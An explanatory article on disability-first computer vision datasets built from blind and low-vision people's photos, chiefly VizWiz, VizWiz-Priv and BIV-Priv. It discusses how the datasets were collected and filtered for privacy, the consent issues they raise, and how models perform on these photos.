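# Disability-first datasets in computer vision: how they are built and the ethics of sharing them

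## What a disability-first dataset is

A disability-first dataset is a collection of images or video that disabled people supply and that is meant to serve them first. Developers use these datasets to train and test recognition software in computer vision, the branch of AI in which programs interpret images. Much of the research concerns people who are blind or have low vision, many of whom photograph things to find out what they are.

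Blind people's photos look different from the ones on the web. On a shop's website, a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero typically sits square to the camera, evenly lit, with its whole name in view. A blind person's photo of the same product included the word "Zero" but left "Sprite" outside the frame. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) gave this photo to four vision-language models, programs that take in an image and reply in words. One identified the product as Dr Pepper and three as Pepsi. All four also failed on a sideways, blurred photo of a box of the medicine Mucinex with half of the "M" cut off. Three of them got it right in a second photo, which had the whole letter just inside the frame. The researchers kept only photos in which sighted annotators could identify the product. The best model identified 98% of products in blind people's clean photos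 and 75% in their flawed ones.

### Why unfamiliar photos cause errors

A model of this kind learns from examples. Developers assemble a training set, which may hold thousands or billions of images, each with a label or caption. They then run a procedure that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the labels. They set aside other images as a test set. Because the model was not trained on these, the share it gets right is an estimate of how well it will do on new images. To compare models, researchers agree on a fixed dataset and scoring rule, called a benchmark.

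The estimate holds only for new images of the same kind. Training strengthens a model's reliance on whatever distinguishes the labels in its training images. If brand names in those images are nearly always sharp and complete, the model can identify products by name alone, without learning the weaker cues, such as a carton's colour, that people use when the name is missing. Garg and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with blurred photos. This remains a hypothesis because the companies behind the two best models they tested do not disclose their training data.

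Average accuracy makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose one image in a hundred in a training set came from a blind photographer. A model that failed on all of those images and succeeded on the rest would be right 99% of the time. It would also score 99% on a test set with the same mix, and 100% on a test set with no images from blind photographers.

Large image collections contain very few photos like those blind people take. Developers mostly take their images from the web, and Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, point out that somebody has already judged every web photo "worthy to upload to the internet". Blind photographers cannot make that judgement by eye. Dataset builders then usually discard the poor web photos. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, had crowdworkers review 39,181 photos by blind people.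 About half had a flaw, most often blur or bad framing, and in 14.8% the workers could not recognise the content.

Objects that matter to blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices, are also underrepresented in large web datasets. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) searched the captions of three such datasets. After adjusting for the number of synonyms, they found these objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. Models trained on larger web datasets did better overall, but the performance gap between the two kinds of object stayed roughly the same. Judging by the older models they tested, collecting more web data is unlikely to close that gap.

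### The definition and what it opposes

The term "disability-first" comes from *Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had just built ORBIT, a dataset of videos in which blind and low-vision people film their own belongings. They describe an approach "used to serve a disability community first", which may later serve everybody through the innovation it makes possible. The contributors, whose photos, videos or recordings go into the dataset, are members of that community.

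Theodorou and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice, in which someone builds a dataset for the general public and others later adapt it for disabled users. By then the builders have already decided which objects to include and which photos are good enough. In ORBIT, a video met the quality standard if the object came into view at any point. A stricter rule would have removed the conditions the software has to cope with.

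They also object to developers who have no blind contributors using stand-ins, such as photos taken by sighted people or good photos blurred by computer. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) advises against simulating disability in general, partly because it leaves people with a low opinion of what disabled people can do, though it concedes that the shortage of data makes simulation tempting. Simulated flaws may also be a poor technical substitute for real ones. Chiu and colleagues ran five existing methods for scoring image quality, some of them trained on artificially distorted pictures, on blind people's photos. The scores for recognisable and unrecognisable photos overlapped so heavily that none of the methods could distinguish them. One likely reason is that computer-made blur does not look like the blur from a moving hand or a badly focused lens.

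Garg and colleagues nonetheless recommend degrading clean product photos in controlled steps and training models on the results, provided that developers also use and test on photos from real users. This seems a sensible compromise, because synthetic images can help train a model, but checking whether the training worked requires real photos.

Finally, Theodorou and colleagues oppose the habit of treating disabled people's data as outliers, data points that lie far from the rest. Trewin explains in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) that machine learning finds patterns across many examples, so developers often regard an unusual example as noise and discard it. If they keep it, the model may have too few similar examples to find a pattern, and a more complicated model that accommodates it may perform worse on new data.

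The term "disability-first" has since spread beyond ORBIT. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, apply it to ASL Citizen, a collection of sign-language videos, and to VizWiz, which consists of photos that blind people sent to a live help service. VizWiz fits the term less well, because its users were trying to get an answer, not to build a dataset, and sighted crowdworkers wrote the labels. Tang and colleagues want disabled people to shape the labelling as well as supply the data. *AccessShare* (2024), a study of data sharing designed together with blind people, raises a related complaint that data stewards, rather than the blind contributors themselves, have checked the images in disability-first datasets for personal information. Data stewards are the researchers or organisations that hold a dataset and decide what to release, to whom and on what terms. As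 currently used, then, "disability-first" describes whom a dataset is for and who supplied it, but not who controls it.

### Accessibility datasets, and why there are so few

"Accessibility dataset" is a broader term for any data from disabled people or older adults that can train or test AI, whatever the reason for collecting it. Kamikubo, Dwivedi and Kacorri searched for more than two years and found 137 such datasets from 1984 to 2020 (*Sharing Practices for Datasets Related to Accessibility and Aging*, 2021). The datasets include voice recordings, eye-tracking data from autistic children and movement data from people with Parkinson's disease. A medical team's recordings of how its patients walk would count even if the team never planned to build anything for them. The reviewers left out collections where they could not confirm that disabled people had contributed. This excluded some sign-language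 videos, because hearing researchers sometimes imitate signs on camera and call themselves "signers".

A total of 137 datasets over more than three decades is small. On Kaggle, a popular site for sharing machine-learning data, the same reviewers found that under 0.15% of datasets related to disability or ageing, and only four met their criteria. Mary Bellard, who oversaw Microsoft's funding programme for accessibility AI, called the situation a "data desert" in the company's *Shrinking the ‘data desert’*.

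Part of the explanation is that the groups are small and varied. Trewin notes that impairments differ in kind and severity and change over time, and that one person may have several, so a balanced sample is much harder to gather than it would be for age or gender. Small datasets are also difficult to pool because researchers have often built each one around a single narrow task.

Labelling is slow and takes knowledge that ordinary crowdworkers lack. Sign-language video needs annotators who are fluent in the language and have some linguistic training. Tang and colleagues describe labelling problems in the largest English collection of stuttered speech. Its annotators worked from written descriptions and audio examples, and their agreement on which clips contained a prolonged sound scored only 0.11, where 1 would be complete agreement. When researchers who stutter rechecked 2,621 of the clips,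 they changed the labels on more than a quarter. Even grocery photos can be slow to label, and four researchers on Garg's team spent more than three months on the flawed ones.

Privacy is another concern. Personally identifiable information (PII) is anything in an image or its label that could show who a person is, such as a face, a name or an address. Removing it is difficult because faces can be reflected in window panes and dark monitor screens. Even after all of it is removed, contributors may still be at risk of re-identification, which means someone working out who they are from supposedly anonymous data, often by combining clues. Gurari and colleagues give the example of a photo that shows a postcode or the menu of a local restaurant. Someone might identify the photographer by combining that clue with the local library's list of blind members.

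People have good reason to worry about disclosing a disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which job applications that disclosed a disability drew 26% fewer positive replies from employers, although the disability was unlikely to affect the work. Researchers, in turn, are cautious about sharing data. The 2021 review by Kamikubo and colleagues cites a survey of 509 papers on wellness, accessibility and ageing from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, which found that three had made their data public.

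### Four ways of obtaining the images

Researchers have found four main routes around the shortage:

- They can keep the by-product of a help service. VizWiz began as a phone app through which blind people sent a photo with a spoken question, and Gurari and colleagues turned the material into a dataset for visual question answering, the task of answering a question about an image.
- They can commission a collection, as the ORBIT team did when it asked blind people to film things they owned.
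- They can stage the scene with props. Tseng, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *BIV-Priv-Seg*, used pictures that 26 blind or low-vision photographers had taken of objects such as a fake medical bill.
- They can keep the data from a user study. Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri (2023), in *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, interviewed 13 blind people about sharing the photos they had just taken at home while testing a recognition app on smartglasses.

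The first route gives the most natural photos, because people took them to find something out, without a dataset in mind. For the same reason, the photos contain a great deal that those people would not have chosen to publish. A commissioned collection lets the stewards explain the purpose beforehand and ask for exactly what they need.

ORBIT needed several videos of each object because it was meant for teachable object recognisers, apps that learn to recognise a user's own things from a few photos or videos the user supplies. Such an app should be able to find the user's own mug, not just any mug. This depends on few-shot learning, in which a model learns to recognise something new from typically five to ten examples. VizWiz does not suit this purpose because it lacks the several examples of each object that few-shot methods need. Commissioning a dataset takes effort, nearly all of it from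 the contributors.

Researchers building software to warn blind users that a bank card is in the picture need photos of bank cards. They can use props, because they usually cannot save or share photos of real cards. The photographer's home still appears in the background, so Tseng's team had to check every picture for the photographers' own details and remove some. Building a dataset from a user study takes little extra work, because the photos already exist, but the dataset tends to be small.

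### The conflict over sharing

In all four routes, the details that make a photo useful to a developer can also reveal private information. Software for blind people has to work on real pill bottles and letters in people's kitchens, and photos of those show what medicine someone takes and where they live. The smaller the group, the easier it is to identify a person from a picture, which also reveals their disability. A blind contributor cannot visually check a photo for such details before submitting it. Yet withholding the data also harms disabled people, because the software keeps working badly for them. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) called for benchmark datasets from disabled people and warned in the same sentence of the "complex ethical issues" in creating them.

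A steward's options depend largely on the terms of release. Open release lets anyone download and reuse the data under a licence. It reaches the most developers, including those who would never have thought of working on accessibility, but nobody can recall the copies if a name is later found in the data. Under controlled access, people have to apply for the data or sign an agreement limiting its use. This prevents some misuse but also some useful work. The 13 people in the 2023 interviews mostly wanted their photos to help improve the technology. Many were much less willing to see companies use the pictures commercially, even though nearly all already relied on commercial apps to read text and identify objects.

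## VizWiz: photos from a live help service

VizWiz was a phone app for years before it became a dataset. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) introduced an iPhone app that let a blind person take a photo, speak a question about it and hear answers from sighted strangers. At the time, a phone program that read printed text aloud could cost $1,000, and such programs often failed on product labels and handwritten menus. No software could reliably answer an open question such as "How much is the cheeseburger?", so the researchers paid people to answer.

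### How the app worked

The strangers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Finding a free worker can take longer than getting the answer, so the server began recruiting as soon as the user opened the app and gave workers old questions until the new one arrived. In a week-long trial, 11 blind people asked 82 questions. They waited a little over two minutes on average for the first answer, and each question cost the researchers about seven cents. The first answer was correct 87% of the time, counting accurate explanations of why the worker could not help. About a third of the photos did not show enough to answer the question, nearly always because they were too dark or too blurred.

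The team released a free public version on 31 May 2011. Users could send questions to Mechanical Turk workers, to a commercial image-recognition service with human backup, or to their own contacts by email, Facebook or Twitter. In the first year, 5,329 people asked 40,748 questions. In *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People*, Brady, Morris and colleagues (2013) sorted a random 1,000 of them. In 41% the user wanted to know what something was, in 24% what it looked like, and in 17% what some text said. Most of the rest were failed recordings. Food and drink were the most common subject, but the questions ranged widely. One person asked how many lines a pregnancy test showed, and a woman looking after a sick child asked whether the baby had a rash on its head.

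### From 72,205 questions to 31,173

Over four years, 11,045 people used the app to ask 72,205 questions, each made up of a photo and a recording. Gurari and colleagues started with the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to anonymous sharing. They first removed identifying information outside the picture itself. Mechanical Turk workers transcribed the recordings so that the dataset would contain no voices, and the team re-saved every image to strip out hidden data such as where it was taken.

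Crowd workers then looked at each photo and rejected it if they saw part of a person's face, a full name, an address, a bank or credit card number, or anything else that might identify the photographer. Two of the team's own experts then reviewed the remaining photos. In the same phase, the team dropped every question with fewer than two words, which usually meant the recording had failed.

| Stage | Number of questions |
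|---|---|
| Users asked through the app | 72,205 |
| Askers had agreed to anonymous sharing | 48,169 |
| Crowd workers removed | 4,626 |
| Experts removed | 2,693 |
| Team dropped for lack of a question | 7,477 |
| Remainder, by subtraction | 33,373 |
| Team released in 2018 | 31,173 |

The last two figures differ by 2,200, and neither the paper nor its supplement explains why. The released total matches the sum of the three parts into which the team divided the data for training and testing, so the missing questions must have dropped out before that division.

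The experts sorted their removals into five categories, with a small remainder marked "other":

- personally identifying information, such as faces, financial statements and prescriptions (895 questions)
- location, such as addressed mail or a recognisable business (377)
- indecent content, such as nudity or swearing (55)
- suspicious complex scenes, in which the reviewer thought there might be something private but could not find it (725)
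- suspicious low-quality images, in which somebody might recover private details by sharpening or darkening the picture (578)

For every five photos that the crowd workers rejected, the experts rejected about three more. Gurari and colleagues attribute this to training. A crowd worker checking for names and faces would have little reason to reject a photo of a restaurant menu without knowing about the libraries' lists of blind members. Most people also wouldn't look for faces in reflections or consider what image-editing software could reveal in an overexposed photo.

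Even the experts often disagreed. When three of them tested an early version of the categories on 1,000 random questions, they flagged 64, and in 44 of those cases only one expert had objected. Most of the disputes were over blurred or cluttered pictures. In response, the team added the two "suspicious" categories and removed photos when in doubt. Those two categories accounted for nearly half of what the experts removed. This policy was cautious, but given how often trained reviewers disagreed, something private probably slipped through. For the low-quality category, reviewers also had to guess what would stay unreadable, because a blur that hid a name from the software of 2018 may not hide it from later software.

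The filtering also weakened the dataset. Blur and clutter make blind people's photos hard for software to interpret, and the reviewers were removing some blurred photos and cluttered scenes on suspicion alone. To check that the remaining photos were not all tidy pictures of single objects, Gurari and colleagues averaged all the images and got a plain grey rectangle. This shows that the photos share no common layout, but it gives little indication of how many difficult scenes were removed.

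Privacy filtering can distort the data that remains. Reviewers removed photos of mail if they could read the address, so the surviving ones are likely to be those in which nobody can. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, hosts a copy of the data called *VizWiz VQA*. In one example there, a user asks who a piece of mail is for and where it is from. Eight of the ten answers are "unanswerable", and a ninth worker complains that the envelope is not fully in view. A model trained on many such examples could learn that questions about mail have no answer, even though users wanted help reading mail. Gurari and colleagues suggested filling such gaps with artificial examples, so that nobody would have to share real letters or prescriptions.

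### Ten new answers, and the questions without one

The answers users originally received were of little use for training because they came through several channels and the app prioritized speed. The team therefore paid Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to answer every question again, with ten workers per question, which produced 311,730 answers. The workers saw the photo and the typed question and had to reply with a brief phrase. Two-thirds of the answers are a single word.

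Collecting ten answers to each question shows disagreements that one answer would hide. Asked the colour of something in another photo in the Hugging Face copy, eight workers wrote "white" and two wrote "light purple". For 73% of all questions, more than three of the ten workers gave exactly the same answer. Real agreement must be higher, because this count treats synonyms as different answers. But all ten workers were outside the situation they were asked about. Gurari and colleagues describe the result as "common sense from sighted people", and the person who asked never got to say which answer was useful.

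Workers who could not answer a question wrote "unsuitable image" if the photo was too poor, for instance entirely black or badly blurred, and "unanswerable" if the photo did not contain the information. At least half of the workers chose one of these labels for 28.63% of the questions. This figure includes clear photos that lacked the answer, such as a sharp, well-lit photo of the wrong side of a packet. A separate count, of photos that at least two workers had called unsuitable, also came to 28%.

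Earlier datasets for visual question answering had almost no unanswerable questions. Their builders usually asked sighted people to make up questions about a picture they could see, so the picture nearly always contained the answer. Researchers who wanted unanswerable questions had to create them by pairing pictures with unrelated questions. Blind users can't check their photos before asking, so software for them has to detect when the photo doesn't show the answer. This matters most for questions about things like pills, where a confident guess could do harm. Gurari and colleagues therefore set two tasks for the dataset: answering the question and predicting whether it can be answered at all.

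The 28% figure does not measure how many users the app failed, because a worker on the live service who could not answer could explain what was wrong, and the user could try again. Brady and colleagues describe a user who wanted to know how to cook a boxed meal. One worker replied that the box was mostly out of frame to the right, another that the instructions were probably on the other side, and after more than ten minutes a third read out the temperature and cooking time. The 2018 dataset presents each photo alone with its ten short answers, so the label "unanswerable" records a failed attempt without the advice that helped the user succeed on the next one.

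### The datasets built on the same photos

Once the photos were public, researchers could add new labels to them without asking anybody for new pictures. The main additions serve different purposes:

- **Captions.** *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) presents VizWiz-Captions, with five descriptions for each of 39,181 photos. The total is larger than in 2018 because the photos come from two earlier collections.
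- **Image quality.** VizWiz-QualityIssues holds the flaw labels that Chiu and colleagues collected for the same photos. One aim is to tell photographers at once that a picture is unusable, so that they do not wait for a human to say so.
- **Location of the answer.** Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022) marked the part of the photo that contains the answer. This allows a test of whether a model looked in the right place or was merely lucky.
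- **Few-shot localisation.** Ishmam, Shovon and colleagues (2023), in *From Image to Language*, a survey of visual question answering, also list a dataset by Tseng and colleagues for finding objects in a photo by few-shot learning.
- **Several right answers.** VQA-AnswerTherapy outlines a region for each of the different answers that people gave to one question. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), which proposes a question-answering method for blind and low-vision users, draws on it as a resource for ambiguous questions.
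- **Long answers.** VizWiz-LF holds 4,200 answers of a sentence or more, written by human experts and by six AI models, among them GPT-4V and Gemini.

Gurari's group has also run public competitions on this material. By 2022, according to SIGACCESS's *VizWiz Grand Challenge Workshop at CVPR 2022* (2022), the competitions were using more than 40,000 images along with 3,822 videos by blind people. Gurari and colleagues scheduled another workshop for 4 June 2026. The photos are also used outside accessibility research. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "VizWiz-VQA"* describes a version packaged for "one-click evaluations" of large general-purpose models. That version has 4,319 questions for checking a model during development, compared with 3,173 in the 2018 release, so the dataset has changed over time.

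New labels can change what a photo reveals. Someone who asks "What is this?" about a tin of soup directs attention to the tin, but the caption writers in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* had instructions to describe everything in the picture that might matter to a blind person. That is sensible for training a captioning program, but it can also turn the background of someone's kitchen into searchable text. Collecting the long answers from GPT-4V and Gemini also meant sending users' photos to the companies that make those models, because the models run on the companies' servers.

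### What users agreed to

Brady and colleagues report that 74% of users accepted a disclaimer that allowed researchers to use their questions and photos. The remaining quarter could evidently still use the app. This made the consent good in one important respect, because nobody had to give researchers their photos to get help. Gurari and colleagues respected the refusals by leaving out those users' questions, a third of the total.

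It is harder to know what the people who accepted thought they were agreeing to. Brady and colleagues describe permission for research, while Gurari and colleagues describe anonymous sharing, and the 2018 paper does not quote the disclaimer. A user could have agreed to either without realising that anyone would be able to download the photos. Academic Torrents, a site where people share files directly between their own computers, lists the 2018 version as *VizWiz v1.0 dataset (Answering Visual Questions from Blind People)*, under a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone, including companies, to copy and adapt it. Gurari's team cannot correct or withdraw copies shared this way.

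Users could not have foreseen the reuse in any detail. Gurari and colleagues date the spread of datasets for visual question answering to the three years before their own paper, and the app had already been running for about four years when that period began. Someone who accepted the disclaimer in 2011 might have expected researchers to study the questions, as Brady and colleagues did, but could hardly have imagined the questions becoming part of the standard tests for commercial AI models. Many people also used the app only briefly. In a random sample of 100 users, Brady and colleagues found that 45 had used it on a single day. Photos those users took to try out the app may still be in use in 2026.

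In one study, users of the app also preferred asking paid workers to asking friends. Brady, Zhong and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Appropriateness of Social Network Question Asking*, gave participants $25 of credit for a month. Questions to paid workers reduced the balance, questions to friends were free, and participants could keep whatever was left. The 23 active participants sent only two of their 170 questions to friends, and they sent both of those to paid workers as well. This was partly because they wanted fast answers and partly because they were reluctant to burden friends. One participant also valued the fact that the paid workers were "entirely anonymous", and the researchers point out that it would be awkward to ask friends to identify the sender of a letter and learn that it was a debt collector.

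VizWiz users had chosen to show a photo briefly to a stranger. Publication makes the same photo available to everybody, including neighbours and colleagues who might recognise the room. The filtering was meant to make this wider exposure harmless, and for most photos it probably did. Still, being comfortable with showing a photo to a stranger did not mean that a user accepted its publication.

Finally, users could not look through the photos they were sharing, and Gurari and colleagues describe no stage at which users could have the contents described to them and withdraw some photos before release. Such a stage would have been awkward to arrange because the app identified people only by an anonymous number for their phone. But the researchers had sent invitations through the app for the spending experiment in 2012, and they could have asked about publication the same way while the app was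 still in regular use. This would not have reached the other people in the photos. Users asked how old a man looked and whether a girlfriend was attractive, and those people had not agreed to anything and were protected only by the removal of faces.

### What the method gained

Despite these weaknesses, a commissioned study would struggle to match this material. More than 11,000 people used the app when they chose, and they only had to ask for help they wanted anyway. Their questions differ sharply from those that researchers had invented. Of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz, only 824 were among the 3,000 most common in VQA 2.0, a leading dataset built from web photos. Models of the time were limited to a fixed list of answers, so a model trained on VQA 2.0 could not produce most of the answers blind users needed.

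Many of the questions require reading text, for example to find the safe dose of a medicine. Gurari told Microsoft that computer vision research had often treated reading as a separate problem from recognising objects or coping with bad photos. A blind person holding a medicine bottle needs software that does all three at once. The spoken questions were also difficult to work with because people greeted the listener, said thank you, or began talking before the recording started. One question reads, in full, "oven set to thanks?", which a team writing its own questions would be unlikely to think of.

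Some of the claims for natural data are too strong, though. Not every photo records a need, because many people began by photographing something they could already identify by touch, such as a cane, presumably to see whether the app worked. The 25 most active users asked an average of 283 questions each, or roughly 7,000 of the about 40,000 asked in the first year. If many photos from one home remain in the dataset, a recurring carpet or worktop could let somebody connect them and learn more than any single photo reveals. Because the app collected no demographic information, nobody can check whether the contributors were typical of blind people in age, income or degree of sight. The claim that blind people took the photos also assumes, reasonably, that few others would have wanted the app.

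The VizWiz dataset is disability-first by the basic criterion of Theodorou and colleagues, because Gurari and colleagues released it so that developers would build better tools for blind people, and general testing of AI models came afterwards. A stricter definition would require contributors to know that they are making a dataset and to have some say in it, and VizWiz does not meet it. The VizWiz app has a stronger claim to being disability-first, because Bigham and colleagues asked 11 blind people what they would use such a service for before the first trial, and every user benefited from it straight away.

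## VizWiz-Priv and BIV-Priv: photos of private things

Software that warns blind users about private things in their photos has to be trained on photos of private things, which a data steward should not publish. VizWiz-Priv gets around this problem by using real photos from the VizWiz app with the private parts cut out, while BIV-Priv uses photos of props, such as a fake medical bill. Danna Gurari, who led the work on the 2018 VizWiz dataset, worked on both.

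### Cutting out the private parts

*VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) started with 13,626 photos that the 2018 dataset had left out, either because they came without a question or because a reviewer had flagged them. All came from users who had agreed to anonymous sharing. Under the app's terms, which the paper quotes, photos might be "released as data sets" after personally identifying information was removed, so these photos could not be published as they were.

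Three people who had helped design the labelling tool tried it on 120 photos, resolved their differences and arrived at 23 categories. Some were objects, such as faces, tattoos and pregnancy test results. Others were places where private text appears, such as letters, pill bottles and computer screens. One annotator then went through every photo, outlining each private region and assigning it a category, and two experts corrected the work. To check consistency, the experts separately labelled 250 photos. At least one expert flagged 135, and both flagged 109 of those. The reviewers in the 2018 trial had agreed much less often about which photos to flag.

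The annotators found 8,862 private regions in 5,537 photos. Text, most often on loose papers, made up 58% of the regions, and faces made up about three-quarters of the rest.

The team then deleted every private region. A model could learn from this that any photo with a hole in it is private, so the team cut holes of the same shapes, in the same positions, out of the roughly 8,100 photos that showed nothing private. In one version of the dataset, a program filled the holes with invented content to match the surroundings, and in the other, a flat average colour filled them. The team released both versions publicly with the labels, but not the original photos.

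### How common private content was

Private content appears in 5,537 of 44,799 photos, or 12.4%. The paper gives this rate as "roughly 12%" in one place and "over 10%" in another, and Tseng and colleagues repeat the second figure. The total combines the 13,626 photos examined in 2019 with the 31,173 released in 2018. Some sources give a rate of about 13%, but that figure does not come from this paper.

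The paper describes the result as a share of "all pictures taken by blind people", which is too broad. The count covers one app and excludes everyone who refused to share, and people who photographed private things may have been more likely to refuse. It is also missing 3,370 of the 48,169 photos whose owners had agreed. The rate would be 11.5% if none of the missing photos were private and 18.5% if all of them were.

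Of the 13,626 photos, 2,685 had a question attached, so the 2018 reviewers must have left them out on privacy grounds. The 2019 annotators found private content in only 1,403 of them, so the reviewers' caution also excluded 1,282 photos in which the annotators found none.

In 875 of those 1,403 cases, or 62%, the user was asking about the private thing itself. This was true of 58 of the 59 photos of pregnancy tests and 83% of those showing pill bottles or boxes. In about 81% of the photos with a face, however, removing the face would not have affected the answer. Software that blacked out everything private would therefore protect bystanders, usually without affecting the answer, but it would stop a blind person from reading a prescription. Gurari and colleagues therefore added a second task, predicting whether a question needs the private content. Models given both the photo and the question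 beat random guessing by at least 30 percentage points.

### What a model learns from a photo with a hole in it

The team trained the same kind of model on different sets of photos and tested each version on unmasked VizWiz photos, a test outsiders could not run. They scored each version by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks private photos above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

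A model trained on VISPR, a collection of photos from Flickr and Twitter, scored 78.0%. Training on unmasked VizWiz photos raised this by about two points. Training on the masked versions lowered it to 68.5% or 69.6%, depending on how the team had filled the masked areas. Even for a test on blind people's photos, masked photos by blind people were worse training material than intact photos that other people had posted online, probably because the letter or face was gone and the model learned quirks of the filling.

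The masked photos still had some value. A model trained on them together with the VISPR photos scored 78.3% or 80.2%, higher than one trained on VISPR alone. The model learned what private things look like from VISPR's web photos, and presumably learned from the masked ones about the rooms and camera angles in which blind people photograph such things.

Outside researchers can also test models on the masked photos, but these are an imperfect substitute for the originals. Across the ten models, the correlation between scores on the original and masked photos ranged from 0.70 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

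### Photographing props

*Disability-First Design and Creation of A Dataset Showing Private Visual Information* (2023) introduced BIV-Priv. Stangl, a member of the project, explains in an early poster that collecting real private information is "ethically complicated", so the team planned to send blind people objects that contained no one's private information, with instructions in Braille and a QR code. They also planned to check the photos for real private data before releasing them.

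Twenty-six blind or low-vision people took 1,176 photos of 16 types of prop, including a pill bottle, a credit card, a pregnancy test and a tattoo sleeve. They photographed each type in the foreground, as someone might when asking what a letter says, and in the background, as when a letter happens to be lying on the table behind something else.

Before publishing a version with outlines, called BIV-Priv-Seg, Tseng and colleagues looked for the photographers' own PII. Two researchers checked every photo separately, and three discussed any photo that only one of the two had flagged. The team removed 148 photos, or one in eight, which is close to the rate in VizWiz, although the two teams used different definitions.

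Three annotators from the team then outlined the props in the remaining 1,028 photos, with two people working on each photo. If the two outlines matched closely, the team picked one at random. Otherwise, all three annotators reviewed the pair. The result was 967 outlines.

Some photos have no outline because the photographer missed the prop or photographed the blank side of a document. The paper gives their share as 18% in one place and 19% in another, and its test results imply 192 photos, or 18.7%. The team kept them because blind photographers often miss what they are aiming at. Software that warns about private content must also avoid false warnings, or users will learn to ignore it.

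### Which objects models failed to find

Tseng and colleagues tested several models in 2024. The best method combined Grounding DINO, which finds objects matching a typed phrase, with Segment Anything, which outlines them. The researchers measured how well each outline overlapped a human-drawn one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. Average overlap was 91% for the largest third of objects and 57% for the smallest third. It was 83% for objects with text and 59% for those without, and it also fell when the object was not what stood out most in the photo. A pregnancy test at the back of a cluttered table would be hard to outline for all three reasons.

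Models did worst on photos that didn't contain the object they were asked to find. Given the object's name, both this method and GLaMM, a chat model that can outline what it describes, reported a match in all 192 of these photos. Asking for a "private object" instead of, say, a bank statement also lowered average overlap from 73% to 40% for the first method and from 68% to 11% for GLaMM.

These results are now out of date. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same photos, though only on whether a named object was present, not on outlining it. Gemma 3 was right 92% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL 81% and LLaVA-1.6 57%. All three are small models that could plausibly run in a consumer app, and larger ones would probably do better.

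However, a high score on photos that contain the object does not show that a model can tell when the object is missing. When the researchers covered the whole object, Gemma 3 still answered yes 44% of the time. It may have been guessing from the surroundings or the shape of the mask, or it may have been biased toward answering yes.

### Real photos or props

With props, a model can see the whole bank statement, which solves the main problem with masking. According to Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues, BIV-Priv-Seg is the only public dataset of blind and low-vision people's photos in which private objects are visible. The photographers also knew they were helping to make a dataset, which gives BIV-Priv a better claim than VizWiz-Priv to be disability-first. The VizWiz-Priv team had to keep the real private photos to run its tests, so a leak could still have exposed them.

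Props cannot cover the full range of private things that people reveal in real life. BIV-Priv has no category for faces, which account for roughly a third of the private regions in VizWiz-Priv, or for computer screens, the second most common place for private text. A prop cannot replace a living person's face, although a consenting volunteer could pose. A thousand photos are also too few to train a large model from scratch, so Tseng and colleagues aimed the dataset at models that need few or no examples. If the photographers received identical props, a model fine-tuned on these photos might also learn to recognize the particular fake bill and miss other bills.

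Given these gaps, developers would do better to use both datasets. VizWiz-Priv gives the best evidence of what private content appears in real photos and why people send it, while BIV-Priv is a fairer test of whether software can find a private object. Neither is a good basis for estimating how often a warning system would fail in daily use.

### What blind people call private

Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind or low-vision people in the United States who already used AI tools. Many of their worries were about things other than documents. One woman checked her photos for a bra hanging behind her. Another participant worried about capturing a roommate's belongings without being able to tell whose they were. A man would not let an AI tool process photos of a friend's birthday at an expensive restaurant because he feared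 losing his disability benefits, though an object detector would find nothing private in a picture of a dinner table.

The participants also disagreed about whom to trust. One kept medical records away from AI and showed them only to family or to agents of Aira, a service whose sighted staff work under confidentiality agreements. Another gave her mammogram report to ChatGPT and to Be My AI, the assistant in the Be My Eyes app, and liked not having to involve her sister and brother-in-law. A third trusted AI less than family but more than the volunteers on Be My Eyes. For the last two, AI could offer more privacy than some people, even though the photo went to a company.

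That privacy could mean less accurate answers. One participant photographed a pregnancy test and heard several times that it was positive, then took more pictures and heard that it was negative. The participant was relieved, but no sighted person had confirmed the result.

Participants wanted tools that process photos on the phone, keep nothing afterwards and remove sensitive content before anything leaves the device. One participant already uploaded documents in several parts so that a leak would expose only some of the information.

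### How much to hide, and how

Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues tested a compromise between showing a document and covering all of it. Their system locates the text on a private object and blacks out only the high-risk parts, such as an account number. They judged risk using a database of 5,906 news stories about identity theft, giving more weight to information that had led to large losses or had exposed other details.

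This left 26% more of the image visible than covering the whole object did. The share of realistic questions that models considered answerable rose by 11%, but stayed below 40% for every type of object and below 5% for pill bottles. People who inspected 168 of the photos rated the protection at 3.9 out of 5 on average, against 4.2 for covering the whole object. Some failures were serious, including a name left readable in a letter. The system also failed to recognise some blurred text that a person or image-restoration software might still recover.

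A deeper problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the scoring counts only financial loss. It therefore treats a pregnancy test as having no high-risk information, even though Sharma's interviewees gave pregnancy tests as a reason for wanting privacy.

Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, asked which ways of hiding sensitive content blind people prefer. Over video calls, 20 blind or visually impaired people aged 20 to 31 listened to descriptions of 20 sensitive pictures. They rated four methods: blurring, pixelation (turning an area into coarse blocks), masking with a solid shape, and filling the area with invented background. The researchers explained the methods through sound, comparing blurring to a voice on a bad phone line and masking to the beep that covers a private detail in a recording.

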